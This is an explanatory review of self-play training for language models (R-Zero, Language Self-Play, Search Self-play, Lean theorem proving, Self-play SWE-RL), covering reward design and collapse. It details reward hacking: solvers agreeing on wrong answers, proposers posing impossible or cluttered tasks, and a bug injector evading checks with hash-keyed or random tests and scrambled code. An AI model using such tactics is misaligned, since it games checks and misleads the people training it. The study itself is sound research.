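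The two roles' interests follow the same pattern as in verified systems, with agreement in place of the solve rate. More agreement raises both rewards below one half, but above that it raises the solver's reward and lowers the challenger's. The correct answer appears in neither formula. *R-Zero* calls the agreement, a, the solver's "empirical accuracy" and justifies the peak at one half with a bound proportional to p(1 − p), like those described earlier. But p in that bound is the chance of earning the reward, which here means matching the label, so the bound doesn't show that the label is right. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, similarly objects that the reward captures only how confused the solver is.

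Huang and colleagues expect their filter to remove many ambiguous questions, because the solver tends to give scattered answers to them. A question with only two plausible readings could still split the answers evenly, pass the filter and earn the challenger the maximum reward.

A second term discourages repetition by grouping questions with similar wording and subtracting each group's share of the batch from its members' rewards. If a quarter of the batch consists of near-copies of one another, each loses 0.25. The 4-billion-weight (4B) model's average mathematics score was 49.1 with both the penalty and the filter, 45.8 without the penalty, and 47.4 without the filter.

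### Gains, and labels that get worse

Huang and colleagues tested four models on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds. To measure what the challenger's training contributed, they also trained each solver on questions from an untrained challenger.

| Model | Before | Untrained challenger | Full R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
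| OctoThinker 3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker 8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Training the challenger accounted for a third of R-Zero's gain on the 8B Qwen model and for two-thirds or more on the others. R-Zero elsewhere gives the 4B model's final score as 49.1, so differences of under a point mean little. In Absolute Zero, training the proposer added only 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained.

Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on all four models. R-Zero scored higher on mathematics each time, by 1 to 3.5 points, although it had no verifier. R-Zero's questions were about mathematics and Absolute Zero's were about code, so the comparison doesn't show that votes make better labels than an interpreter.

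The labels became less accurate as training went on. The researchers sampled 200 questions after each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the truth. They later checked a sample of 500 with Gemini, which was harsher. They also ran a version in which one model played both roles, so that the challenger and solver shared weights. The table follows the 4B model:

| Round | Score, separate copies | Labels right, GPT-4o (%) | Labels right, Gemini (%) | Score, shared weights | Labels right, shared weights (%) |
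|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | not measured | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

Part of the decline in label accuracy comes from harder questions. The solver saved after round 1 answered 59 per cent of round 1's questions correctly but only 47 per cent of round 3's. The challenger is rewarded for questions that the solver answers inconsistently, where the most common answer appears only slightly more often than the others.

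When the proposer and solver were separate copies of the model, the score peaked in the third round and then fell by 2.6 points, but stayed well above where it began. When they shared weights, it peaked in the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Separate copies may share fewer mistakes, although they start out identical.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later decline. Their 0.6B model began to decline when 71 per cent of its labels were right, while the 4B model kept improving until only 49 per cent were. They suggest that training on self-generated data may also reduce variety and amplify a model's biases. The comparison rules out a single label-accuracy threshold for all model sizes, but wrong labels could still be the main cause if larger models tolerate more of them. The 0.6B model's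 first decline was only a quarter of a point, so it is hard to say when its decline really began.

### Two other systems without labels

Chen and colleagues used the same kind of vote for arithmetic and algebra, with four answers per question and the same weights for proposer and solver. The proposer received a reward of 1 unless all four answers agreed or all four differed. Accuracy rose from 79 to 95 per cent on multiplication and from 44 to 60 per cent on linear equations. Rewarding the solver only for using the right answer format raised accuracy to 83 and 55 per cent, so the vote contributed most of the gain in multiplication but a smaller part of the gain in algebra.

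These are the best scores from any point in 100 training steps, so they would not show a later collapse. In one sample that Chen and colleagues published, the solver was asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. It rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235, but the correct result is about 235.69. If most attempts round the same way, the wrong answer wins the vote and is rewarded. Chen and colleagues warn that the method cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently.

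*EvoLMM* (Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to questions about images and describes the two roles as "cooperative". The solver answers each question five times, and the reward for each answer rises with the number of other answers that match it. The proposer's reward is highest when the answers are moderately spread out. With natural logarithms, the formula gives the proposer about 0.99 for a three–one–one split, 0.04 for five identical answers and 0.13 for five different ones.

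EvoLMM improved a 7B model by 0.6 to 2.7 points on eight benchmarks. A version using the all-or-nothing vote improved slightly on three and got worse on five. The researchers attribute the difference to the smoother reward, which gives the solver a useful signal even when its answers vary widely.

EvoLMM also kept the model close to its starting point. It trained only a small set of added weights for each role and penalised large changes in behaviour. When all the weights were trained instead, most of the gain disappeared, and the proposer sometimes asked repetitive questions. Limiting how far the model could change may be part of why EvoLMM avoided collapse.

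Neither system measured how often its majority answers were right. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about video, compared majority votes with program-generated answers and found that voting would have mislabelled 52.5 per cent of its 7,420 groups of solver answers.

### How sixteen attempts can all earn a reward for the same wrong answer

Voting helps when the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives this as the condition for training on votes. If the solver's wrong attempts give different answers while its correct attempts agree, training makes the solver more likely to answer correctly.

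If most attempts make the same mistake, the process reverses. Suppose a solver answers a question 16 times, and the reward for each attempt is the fraction of the 16 that gave the same answer. The right answer is 9, but 12 attempts give 7 and the other four give 9. Each 7 gets a reward of 0.75 and each 9 gets 0.25. The average reward is 0.625, so training makes 7 more likely and 9 less likely. Once all 16 attempts give 7, every reward equals the average of 1, and the question stops changing the network.

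*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on a majority reward eventually makes the model always give the answer it was most likely to give at the start, whether or not that answer is correct. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models the process as a race between the leading answers, in which the winner is fixed early.

The solver can also find one answer that earns the reward on every question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3B model trained on science questions with a majority reward ended up answering 0 to questions on unrelated subjects. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve for a given solution, it worked out the correct mass, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. All the attempts did the same, so each earned a reward of 1 for a wrong answer.

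Votes nevertheless worked for several rounds in R-Zero, even when about half the labels were wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation based on whether the reward errors across a batch of questions have a component in common. If the labels are wrong in unrelated ways, their effects on the network may largely cancel out. The habit of answering 0 is an extreme case of a shared error, because every question pushes the network in the same direction.

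### Seven combinations of reward and filter

Pu and colleagues tested when self-agreement causes collapse, using the program-prediction loop described at the start. A 4B Qwen model played both roles. They varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** A grounded solver earned 1 for matching the interpreter's output. A self-agreement solver earned the share of its group of 16 that gave the same answer.
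- **The proposer's reward.** Every proposer earned 1 minus the solve rate. A grounded proposer's solve rate came from the interpreter's output, and an ungrounded proposer's from the output it had itself claimed for the program.
- **The data gate.** When on, it admitted only programs that passed the two-run check. When off, it admitted any response the system could parse.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language of 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and "if–then–else", applied to two whole numbers. Each valid expression has exactly one whole-number result, whereas the output of a Python program can depend on the order in which a set prints. The model also can't have seen the language before.

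| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
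| Ungrounded | Self-agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, the third combination reached 0.67 on Python, although neither reward used a correct answer and the interpreter only decided which programs entered training. A plausible reason is that a program with a fixed output has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so the solver's mistakes are less likely to agree with each other.

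With the gate off, all four combinations fell below the untrained model on Python, for two reasons. Self-agreement solvers settled on a shared wrong answer, and within about 200 steps their reward was near its maximum of 1 while their true accuracy was near 0. Grounded solvers failed because the training pool filled with programs whose output changed from run to run, which made the "correct" answer partly arbitrary. Such programs can't be written in the small language, where the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy.

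Once the solver's answers have converged on a wrong answer, the solver earns its maximum reward of 1 for agreement, and a grounded proposer earns its maximum of 1 because the solve rate is 0. Their rewards sum to 2, whereas with a grounded solver they always sum to 1. The proposer's reward is the same for every task, so training has no signal to change its behavior.

This is probably the closest documented case to copies of a model accommodating one another. Each attempt raises the others' rewards by giving the same answer, and training strengthens that behaviour even as accuracy falls. This requires no intent or communication. The attempts run separately, but they come from the same weights, so they tend to favour the same answer, and the reward makes that answer more common. The solver's failures also benefit the proposer, but only as a side effect, because the solver isn't rewarded for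 them.

### Why access to the truth sped up the collapse

When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, training collapsed in fewer steps with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They attribute it to the grounded proposer concentrating on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts agree most easily. Checking the proposer's tasks therefore does not steer the solver towards correct answers when the solver's reward is independent of correctness.

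This explanation is incomplete, because the gate also restricts training to clean programs, and the same pair of rewards reached 0.67 with the gate on. Clean programs alone therefore can't cause the collapse. It may depend on mixing them with the invalid and ambiguous programs that the gate would have removed, but no run isolates that effect. In the small language, the grounded proposer instead ended higher, at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the ungrounded one. The paradox concerns the speed of collapse on Python, and the evidence for it is a comparison of two runs with almost the same final score.

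### How leaky can the gate be?

Pu and colleagues next let a fraction of the rejected programs into training, using the ungrounded proposer and the self-agreement solver. They tried seven leak rates from 0 to 100 per cent.

At a leak rate of 5 per cent, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out program-prediction tasks, the kind the model was practising, fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20 per cent, then fell to 0.004 at 40 per cent. This collapse did not show in a broader score that included other kinds of task, which was 0.329 at 40 per cent, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

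Pu and colleagues cite a theorem that training on a fixed set of tasks becomes harmful when the checker accepts bad cases more often than good ones. Their gate always admitted valid programs, so by that standard a leak of 40 per cent should have been safe. They argue that in self-play the leaked programs also influence what the proposer writes next, which amplifies the damage.

Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's outputs passed the strict gate into the training pool, and learning stalled once the solver had used up the old tasks. Loosening the gate to allow leaks of up to 20 per cent did not increase the supply of new tasks. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

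They also tested whether a mature model could tolerate leaks, by switching from a strict gate to a 5 per cent leak after 150 steps. At step 500, this run scored 0.481, while the run that kept the strict gate scored 0.686. But a run with the same leak from the start ended at 0.668, and it is hard to see why 150 steps without leaks would make a model more fragile. The lower score may be due to variation between runs.

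### Does filtering matter more than reward design?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that without one, no choice of reward is enough. The Python results fit both claims, but in the small language the grounded solvers didn't collapse without the gate. The researchers' explanation is that the language's interpreter acts as a gate by itself. With only 150 test questions per run, the differences there between scores of 0.58 and 0.63 could be due to chance.

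The experiments varied the source of the answers used to compute rewards but kept the shape of the proposer's reward the same. None of the seven combinations included Absolute Zero's rule that a task the solver always fails earns no reward, or the confidence penalties that the paper contrasts with its own approach. The results therefore support filtering as a strong safeguard for one 4B model on program-like tasks, but they don't rule out that a better reward could help.

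In R-Zero, by contrast, when all ten of the solver's answers agree, the challenger gets no reward and the filter drops the question. A solver that always answered 0 would therefore soon have nothing to train on. This may partly explain why R-Zero declined by a few points instead of falling to zero.

The result also doesn't transfer easily to systems like R-Zero, because Pu and colleagues' gate needs an interpreter. For a word problem, R-Zero's filter can check only how often the solver's answers agree, so it lets through a wrong answer that the solver gives seven times out of ten.

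## Language Self-Play, Search Self-play and theorem proving: adding a shared goal to a contest

R-Zero's vote works only when answers can match. If a model writes its own requests for advice, essays or plans, two good answers will rarely be identical, and no interpreter can check them. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) scored answers to such requests with a reward model, a separate network trained to rate answer quality. They began with a pure contest, then added a quality score to both roles' rewards.

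Other designers have added a shared goal to a contest by testing the proposer's questions or introducing a third role as judge. A shared reward term could let the proposer and solver each gain by helping the other, or it could leave the contest unchanged and only remove tasks from which the solver learns nothing.

### A quality score for both roles

In Language Self-Play, one 3B Llama model plays both roles under different prompts. The proposer, called the challenger, writes a request. The solver answers it several times, and a reward model scores each answer. The solver's average reward is the average score, V, and the challenger's reward is −V. These rewards sum to zero, so the researchers call this version LSP-Zero.

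The challenger does best with requests that every answer handles badly, whether they are hard, impossible or meaningless. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourages meaningless text, but impossible requests can be perfectly fluent. Kuba and colleagues print three requests from successive stages of training:

- After 500 rounds, the challenger asked how project work differs between Montessori and traditional classrooms.
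- After 1,000, it asked for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one 12-litre scuba tank.
- After 1,500, it asked for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters.

The solver's own replies to the last two describe them as extremely or highly challenging, "if not impossible".

In some experiments, the contest eventually broke down into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". For example, with one reward model the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when this was plainly unhelpful. Competition did not correct the habit, because the same reward model scored both sides. The challenger could gain only from answers that scored low, and the Python answers were getting high scores.

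The remedy was a quality score, for which a frozen copy of the original model rates each request and answer out of seven. Two points depend on whether the request has an identifiable task and a clear, specific instruction. The other five depend on the answer, including how fully it responds, how well it is organised and whether the user would like its style. The solver earns the reward model's score plus the quality score, and the challenger earns −V plus the average quality score. Their rewards add up to twice the average quality score, so the game is general-sum.

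The following table uses invented scores to show how this changes the incentives:

| Request | Reward model's score | Quality score | Challenger, LSP-Zero | Challenger, with quality | Solver, with quality | Total, with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 6 | 7 | −6 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Clear and hard | 3 | 5 | −3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the pure contest, the challenger earns the most from a nonsense request. With the quality score, it earns the most from a clear, hard one. The solver would still earn more from the easy request, and so would the two as a team. Both roles now have a reason to avoid nonsense, but their interests still conflict over difficulty.

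Five of the seven quality points depend on the answer, so a request that the solver handles badly also lowers the challenger's quality score. If the hard request in the table scored 3 for quality instead of 5, the challenger would earn 0 for it and would do better with the easy one. A shared score like this can therefore encourage the proposer to set easier tasks. But because the two scores are added, a large enough drop in the reward model's score can make up for poor quality.

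Kuba and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the original model's. Wins, ties and losses are equally likely when the original model is compared with itself, so its win rate is about 33 per cent.

| Model | Win rate (%), self-play from the original model | Win rate (%), self-play after training on a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|
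| Before self-play | 33 | 40.9 |
| LSP-Zero | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| With quality score | 40.6 | 43.1 |

When training started from the original model, the quality score added only half a point. It mattered more in the second experiment, where LSP-Zero fell slightly below its starting point.

LSP-Zero did not collapse in either experiment, but both experiments used a different reward model from the one that had favoured Python. Kuba and colleagues found that higher rewards from the earlier model did not bring better AlpacaEval scores for any method, whereas the later model was very reliable. Replacing the reward model may have done as much to prevent collapse as adding the shared term. They don't report comparing the two reward models with and without the shared term.

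### Search Self-play: the shared goal becomes an entry test

In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine. The proposer receives an answer from a public dataset, such as the name "Dr. Will Boyd", searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for facts about him, and writes a question to which he is the answer. The solver sees only the question and can search up to ten times. Another language model then judges whether the solver's reply means the same as the original answer.

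Under the usual adversarial objective, the proposer gets a reward of 1 minus the solve rate. The easiest way for it to win is to write a question that doesn't match its answer, because the solver will then never give that answer.

Lu and colleagues therefore added a cooperative objective. They give the solver every document the proposer found and have it answer without searching. The proposer tries to maximize the solver's accuracy in this setting, because a sound question should be answerable from those documents. The proposer thus aims to write questions that the solver can answer with the documents but not without them.

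Optimising both objectives together proved inefficient. According to Lu and colleagues, the contest is only useful if the question is completely correct, since otherwise the proposer can exploit the error. Adding the two rewards doesn't guarantee correctness. Suppose they count equally. A false question earns the proposer 0 for cooperation and 1 for defeating the solver. A sound question that the solver always answers earns the same total, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for the contest. An ambiguous question that the solver answers half the time with the documents and never without them earns 0.5 for cooperation and 1 for the contest. Its total of 1.5 equals that of a sound question with a solve rate of one half.

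Search Self-play replaces the cooperative reward with rejection sampling. Simple rules first remove questions that are too short, that contain the answer or that the proposer wrote without searching. The system then discards any question the solver can't answer from the proposer's documents, and keeps generating until it has a full batch. Training uses the adversarial objective alone.

This makes the shared goal a filter on which tasks enter the contest. Neither role is rewarded when the solver succeeds using the documents, and the roles remain opposed on the tasks that pass.

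Some degenerate tasks still pass. Lu and colleagues describe a proposer that reads five biographies and asks who was born earliest. The solver can easily answer from those five documents, but the question has no sensible answer when the solver can search the whole encyclopaedia. To discourage such questions, they mixed in documents from other questions' searches, which the proposer had not seen, so a sixth biography could change the answer.

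The table gives average scores for a 7B Qwen model on three benchmarks of general questions and four that require combining several facts:

| Version | General questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No entry test | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Entry test, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| One unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
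| Seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the test, self-play barely improved the model. The test produced most of the gain on general questions. The evidence for adding unrelated documents is weaker because the multi-step scores rise and fall as more are added, which suggests that some of the differences are due to chance.

Another weakness of the test is that the solver might name Boyd without working through the question, because the documents come from searches about him and he appears in most of them. Unrelated documents make that guess only a little harder.

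Training both roles raised the average over all seven benchmarks from 41.5 to 49.5, compared with 44.2 when only the solver was trained and 41.7 when only the proposer was. When the proposer was frozen, the solver's reward soon levelled off near 0.9. When both learned, it rose and then dipped slightly, which Lu and colleagues attribute to harder questions. More ambiguous questions would also cause a dip, although benchmark scores kept improving.

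PasoDoble, a system for mathematics questions, uses the solve rate itself to screen them. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the proposer an extract from a mathematical text, and it writes a question and an answer. A separate solver makes six attempts and earns 1 each time it matches that answer. If the solve rate, p, is above 0.2, the proposer earns 1.1 − p plus a small bonus for variety; otherwise it earns nothing. Zhang and colleagues call the solver's objective "(partially) zero-sum" with the proposer's. Above the cut-off, the two rewards sum to 1.1, leaving aside the bonus, so the proposer and solver share an interest only in getting questions over the cut-off. Judged against GPT-5 mini's answers, the proposer's own answer was right for 31 per cent of questions at or below the cut-off, and for 73 per cent of those above it that the solver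 sometimes missed. The cut-off therefore removes mostly questions with wrong answers, along with some sound hard ones, and leaves about a quarter of the training labels wrong. When the proposer worked without the extracts, the average difficulty of its questions fell from about 2.9 to 2.7 on a five-level scale. Zhang and colleagues think it was protecting its reward by avoiding questions that would fall below the cut-off.

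### Provable theorems that teach nothing

In all of these systems, a question might be false or have the wrong answer attached. Formal theorem proving largely removes that problem. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and a false statement has no valid proof. A proposer that earns nothing for unsolved tasks therefore earns nothing for false ones. It can still earn reward for degenerate tasks, but only if they are provable and suitably difficult.

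Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that such tasks took over in long runs. Their system starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. The Conjecturer writes theorem statements, the Solver tries to prove them, and the Guide scores the statements. The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, which range from school to undergraduate mathematics. Each round has three steps:

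1. For each target that the Solver has never proved, the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related statement.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Solver trains on correct proofs of problems that it solves at most half the time. The Conjecturer trains on a difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score.

The difficulty reward is Absolute Zero's 1 − s, except that the easiest 30 per cent of statements in each batch also earn nothing.

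When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide and kept the difficulty reward, the Conjecturer's statements deteriorated after about 4 million model outputs. Their conclusions became long chains of alternatives, like "A or B or C or D". More than 80 per cent of the statements eventually had such conclusions, compared with less than 10 per cent of the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times as long as the average in the targets.

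These statements probably earned high rewards because a chain of alternatives is true if any one of them is true, while the clutter makes a proof harder to find, so a statement can be provable but rarely proved. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer produced far more statements that the Solver could train on, but the Solver proved fewer targets.

The Guide marks each statement on three scales: relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy, which is 1 if the statement contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Otherwise the score is relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), with a maximum of 8. The table shows some invented cases, before the system rescales the rewards within each batch:

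| Statement | Attempts solved | Difficulty reward | Guide's score | Conjecturer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of alternatives | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple and directly useful (relevance 4) | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Simple but unrelated (relevance 1) | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Simple and very useful (relevance 5) | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 8 | 7 |

Because the system multiplies the two parts, difficulty can't make up for a score of zero, as it could in Language Self-Play, which adds its parts. Difficulty can still make up for low relevance. A tidy but unrelated statement that the Solver rarely proves gets the same reward as a useful one that it proves half the time.

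Bailey and colleagues compared four versions of self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets:

- **The full system** proved the most targets throughout. A curve fitted to its progress levelled off at 67.1 per cent of targets proved at least once.
- **Without the Guide**, the fitted limit was 65.5 per cent.
- **With a frozen Conjecturer**, the system did worse still, though better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The Solver soon mastered the kinds of statement that the Conjecturer could write.
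- **With neither the Guide nor the target in the Conjecturer's prompt**, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The 1.6-point gap between the first two is only slightly larger than the 1.1 per cent uncertainty the researchers give for their fitted limits. The full system was also ahead throughout the actual run, so the Guide probably helped, but much less than the collapse in the statements' style might suggest. Training the Conjecturer on difficulty alone still worked better than not training it.

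After 6.3 million generations, the full system had proved more targets than DeepSeek's 671B prover did in four attempts at each. The comparison is useful but uneven, because the full system's smaller model trained on the targets themselves and its run amounted to about 1,900 generations per target. After 8 million generations, the full system had proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning had not proved after 4 million.

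The target in the prompt gives the Conjecturer and Solver a common direction, and the Guide's score removes rewards for cluttered conjectures. The score does not align their incentives, because the Solver never receives it and the Conjecturer earns nothing extra when the Solver proves a target.

A proposer rewarded for intermediate solve rates also needs a solver whose attempts vary. When Bailey and colleagues trained the Solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares answers to the same question, the Solver's attempts became nearly identical. It then proved most statements either every time or never, which left the Conjecturer with almost no reward to learn from. The system ended up no better than CISPO without self-play. Neither role's reward includes a term that encourages the Solver to vary its attempts.

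### Judges that are copies of the players

A copy of the players is a convenient judge, especially for questions that no program can check. But it may miss the same errors they do, and the easiest way to get a high score from it may have little to do with writing good questions or giving correct answers.

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one 3B Qwen model as Proposer, Solver and Judge. The Judge scores both questions and answers. The Proposer's reward is the average of the Judge's score for the question, 1 minus the Judge's average score for the Solver's answers, and a mark for correct formatting. The Solver's reward is the average of the Judge's score for its answer and a formatting mark. The Judge is rewarded only for putting its score in the required format, so training gives it no direct incentive to become generous, but also none to stay accurate as the other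 roles' training changes the shared weights.

The Judge was still useful as a filter, removing questions it scored below 0.7 from the pool on which the Solver trained. The best version raised the average score over 22 benchmarks from 55.3 to 59.9. Without the filter the average was 56.2, and on the eight benchmarks least like the starting questions it fell from 44.0 to 33.1. Leaving the Judge untrained reduced the overall average to 57.2. The Judge's training rewards only formatting, so that loss, if it wasn't chance, probably came from scores the system couldn't read. These results show that a small model can recognise many bad questions, even ones it wrote itself, but they don't measure how often the Judge's scores for answers were right.

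The quality rubric for answers in Language Self-Play has seven criteria, none of which directly covers whether an answer is true or whether the request is possible. In the published reply to the submarine request, the solver warns that the task may be impossible, then sets out a design under neat headings. It states that the pressure at 100 metres is about 1,000 times that at sea level, when the true figure is about 11 times. Kuba and colleagues don't give the reply's score, but a judge following the rubric could award most of the points for clarity and presentation. With the score added, self-play also lowered the model's results on Koala, a group of typical chatbot requests within AlpacaEval. The researchers think this is probably because their method favours structured, orderly requests.

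The Guide in the theorem-proving system held up better, but it needed considerable human help. The base model gave scores in the right format only 55 per cent of the time, so Bailey and colleagues first trained the Guide on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini. They also ran a long trial, read the statements it produced and revised the Guide's instructions to mark down the flaws they found. The final rubric explicitly mentions chains of alternatives, and with the Guide in place these stayed about as rare as in the targets. This shows that the Conjecturer responded to the rubric, but a kind of clutter the researchers had not seen might still have scored well. The number of targets proved is a better test because the rubric does not define it, and by that measure the Guide's advantage was small.

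The Guide was also frozen, so training the Solver and Conjecturer could not make it more lenient. Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kinds of statement that help will change as the Solver improves. They suggest training the Guide on the Solver's progress, for example to give high marks to statements that were soon followed by a proof of the target.

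## Self-play SWE-RL: how a bug-writing proposer could win without teaching

Lean checks proofs by rules that the Conjecturer can't change. In software repair, a test suite usually does the checking, but in Self-play SWE-RL the proposer chooses the tests and writes the scripts that run them. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published the system in December 2025. In an appendix, they explain how a capable enough proposer could earn its highest possible reward while the solver learned nothing.

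A single model, the 32-billion-weight Code World Model, plays both roles under different prompts. As the injector, it puts a bug into a software project's code repository. As the solver, it repairs the bug. Both roles can run commands and edit files, and rewards for both update the same weights. The system starts from real repositories with the software they depend on already installed, but the injector isn't told which tests exist or how to run them.

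### What the injector hands over

The injector submits five files, which together make up the "bug artifact":

- a patch, or list of line-by-line changes, that introduces the bug
- a list of the test files that will decide whether a repair works
- a script that runs those tests
- a parser, a small program that reads the output and records which tests passed
- a second patch that deletes or weakens tests so that they no longer expose the bug

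The second patch also supplies the solver's instructions. The system applies both patches, so the solver starts with broken code and tests that miss the fault. The solver's prompt then shows the second patch in reverse, as improved tests that the code must pass. Wei and colleagues chose tests over written bug reports because a program can't easily judge free text. When they had the model write bug reports, the reports copied the test patch, made little sense and converged on identical patterns.

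The system runs several checks before the solver sees a bug:

1. The listed test files must exist in the original repository and include every file that the second patch changes.
2. On the original code, the script and parser must report a minimum number of passing tests.
3. The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail.
4. The weakened tests must hide at least some of those failures.
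5. Every changed file must contribute to the bug. The system restores one file at a time and checks that at least one failing test then passes.

The system also deletes the repository's history before the solver starts, because the solver might find the original code there. A 2025 report had described similar loopholes in agent evaluations. After each repair, the system restores the original test files, so editing the tests doesn't help the solver.

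The system also makes training tasks from failed repairs. It applies the failed patch to the broken code and asks the solver to fix the result, which Wei and colleagues call a "higher-order bug". A bug made by deleting code mostly requires the solver to rewrite the missing part, whereas a failed repair contains the kind of mistake that programmers make. The system stops after one round because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

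### Rewards for breaking and repairing

The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise, so its average reward is 2s − 1, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. The injector earns 1 − 1.8s when s lies strictly between 0 and 1. With eight attempts, the rewards are:

| Injector's bug | Injector's reward | Solver's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the checks | −1 | no attempts |
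| Solved 0 times in 8 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Solved 1 time in 8 | 0.775 | −0.75 |
| Solved 4 times in 8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Solved 7 times in 8 | −0.575 | 0.75 |
| Solved 8 times in 8 | −0.8 | 1 |

Wei and colleagues describe the two incentives as opposed, since the solver gains from easier bugs and the injector from harder ones. The penalty for unsolved bugs is meant to keep the injector near the limit of what the solver can do. When the solve rate s is strictly between 0 and 1, the two rewards almost cancel, summing to 0.2s. The injector's expected reward peaks at a solve rate of about 0.26, as in Absolute Zero.

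Rescaling the Absolute Zero formula changes the reward for a valid bug. A valid bug that nobody can fix earns only 0.2 more than an invalid one, while a valid bug that the solver fixes once in eight attempts earns 1.575 more than the unfixable one. As written, the formula therefore makes the injector's reward depend mostly on difficulty.

### An injector that sets its own success rate

Suppose the injector's expected reward is highest when the solver has a 26 per cent chance of success. The most direct way to earn that reward is to write a test that ignores the code and passes at random 26 per cent of the time. The solver learns nothing, because its successful attempts differ from its failures only by luck. The training algorithm still reinforces the attempts that passed, so it pushes the network in random directions.

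Wei and colleagues consider three rules that might prevent this, and find a way round each:

- **The same code must always get the same result.** The test can calculate its "random" number from the text of the code. Identical code then always gets the same verdict, but eight different repairs get eight different draws.
- **The original code must pass.** The test can recognise the original by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and let it through.
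- **The injector may not change the tests.** The injector can put the random failure in the program itself, then scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it.

Self-play SWE-RL blocks the simplest way to win without teaching, because the deciding tests must come from the original repository. But the injector still writes the script and the parser, and either could misreport results. The published checks do not include rerunning the same code to look for random failures. When Pu and colleagues removed their data gate, programs with unstable output filled the training pool.

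Wei and colleagues call this injector's strategy dominant, meaning that it does best whatever the solver does, but they concede in a footnote that the version with scrambled code doesn't strictly qualify. The solver could still make every attempt fail, for example by breaking another function. That would cut the injector's expected reward from about 0.37 to −0.8. But it would also lower the solver's average reward from about −0.5 to −1, so the solver's best response is to change nothing.

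The result is still an equilibrium, because the injector already earns its highest expected reward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argued that an equilibrium in the mazes would make Bob as fast as possible everywhere, but this one would leave the solver no better than when it started.

### One kind of difficulty

The second strategy needs much less freedom. An injector with "tunnel vision" finds one property that controls difficulty and keeps increasing it. For example, Absolute Zero's proposer could set longer and longer multiplications. In a code repository, the injector could hide one type of bug in increasingly obfuscated code.

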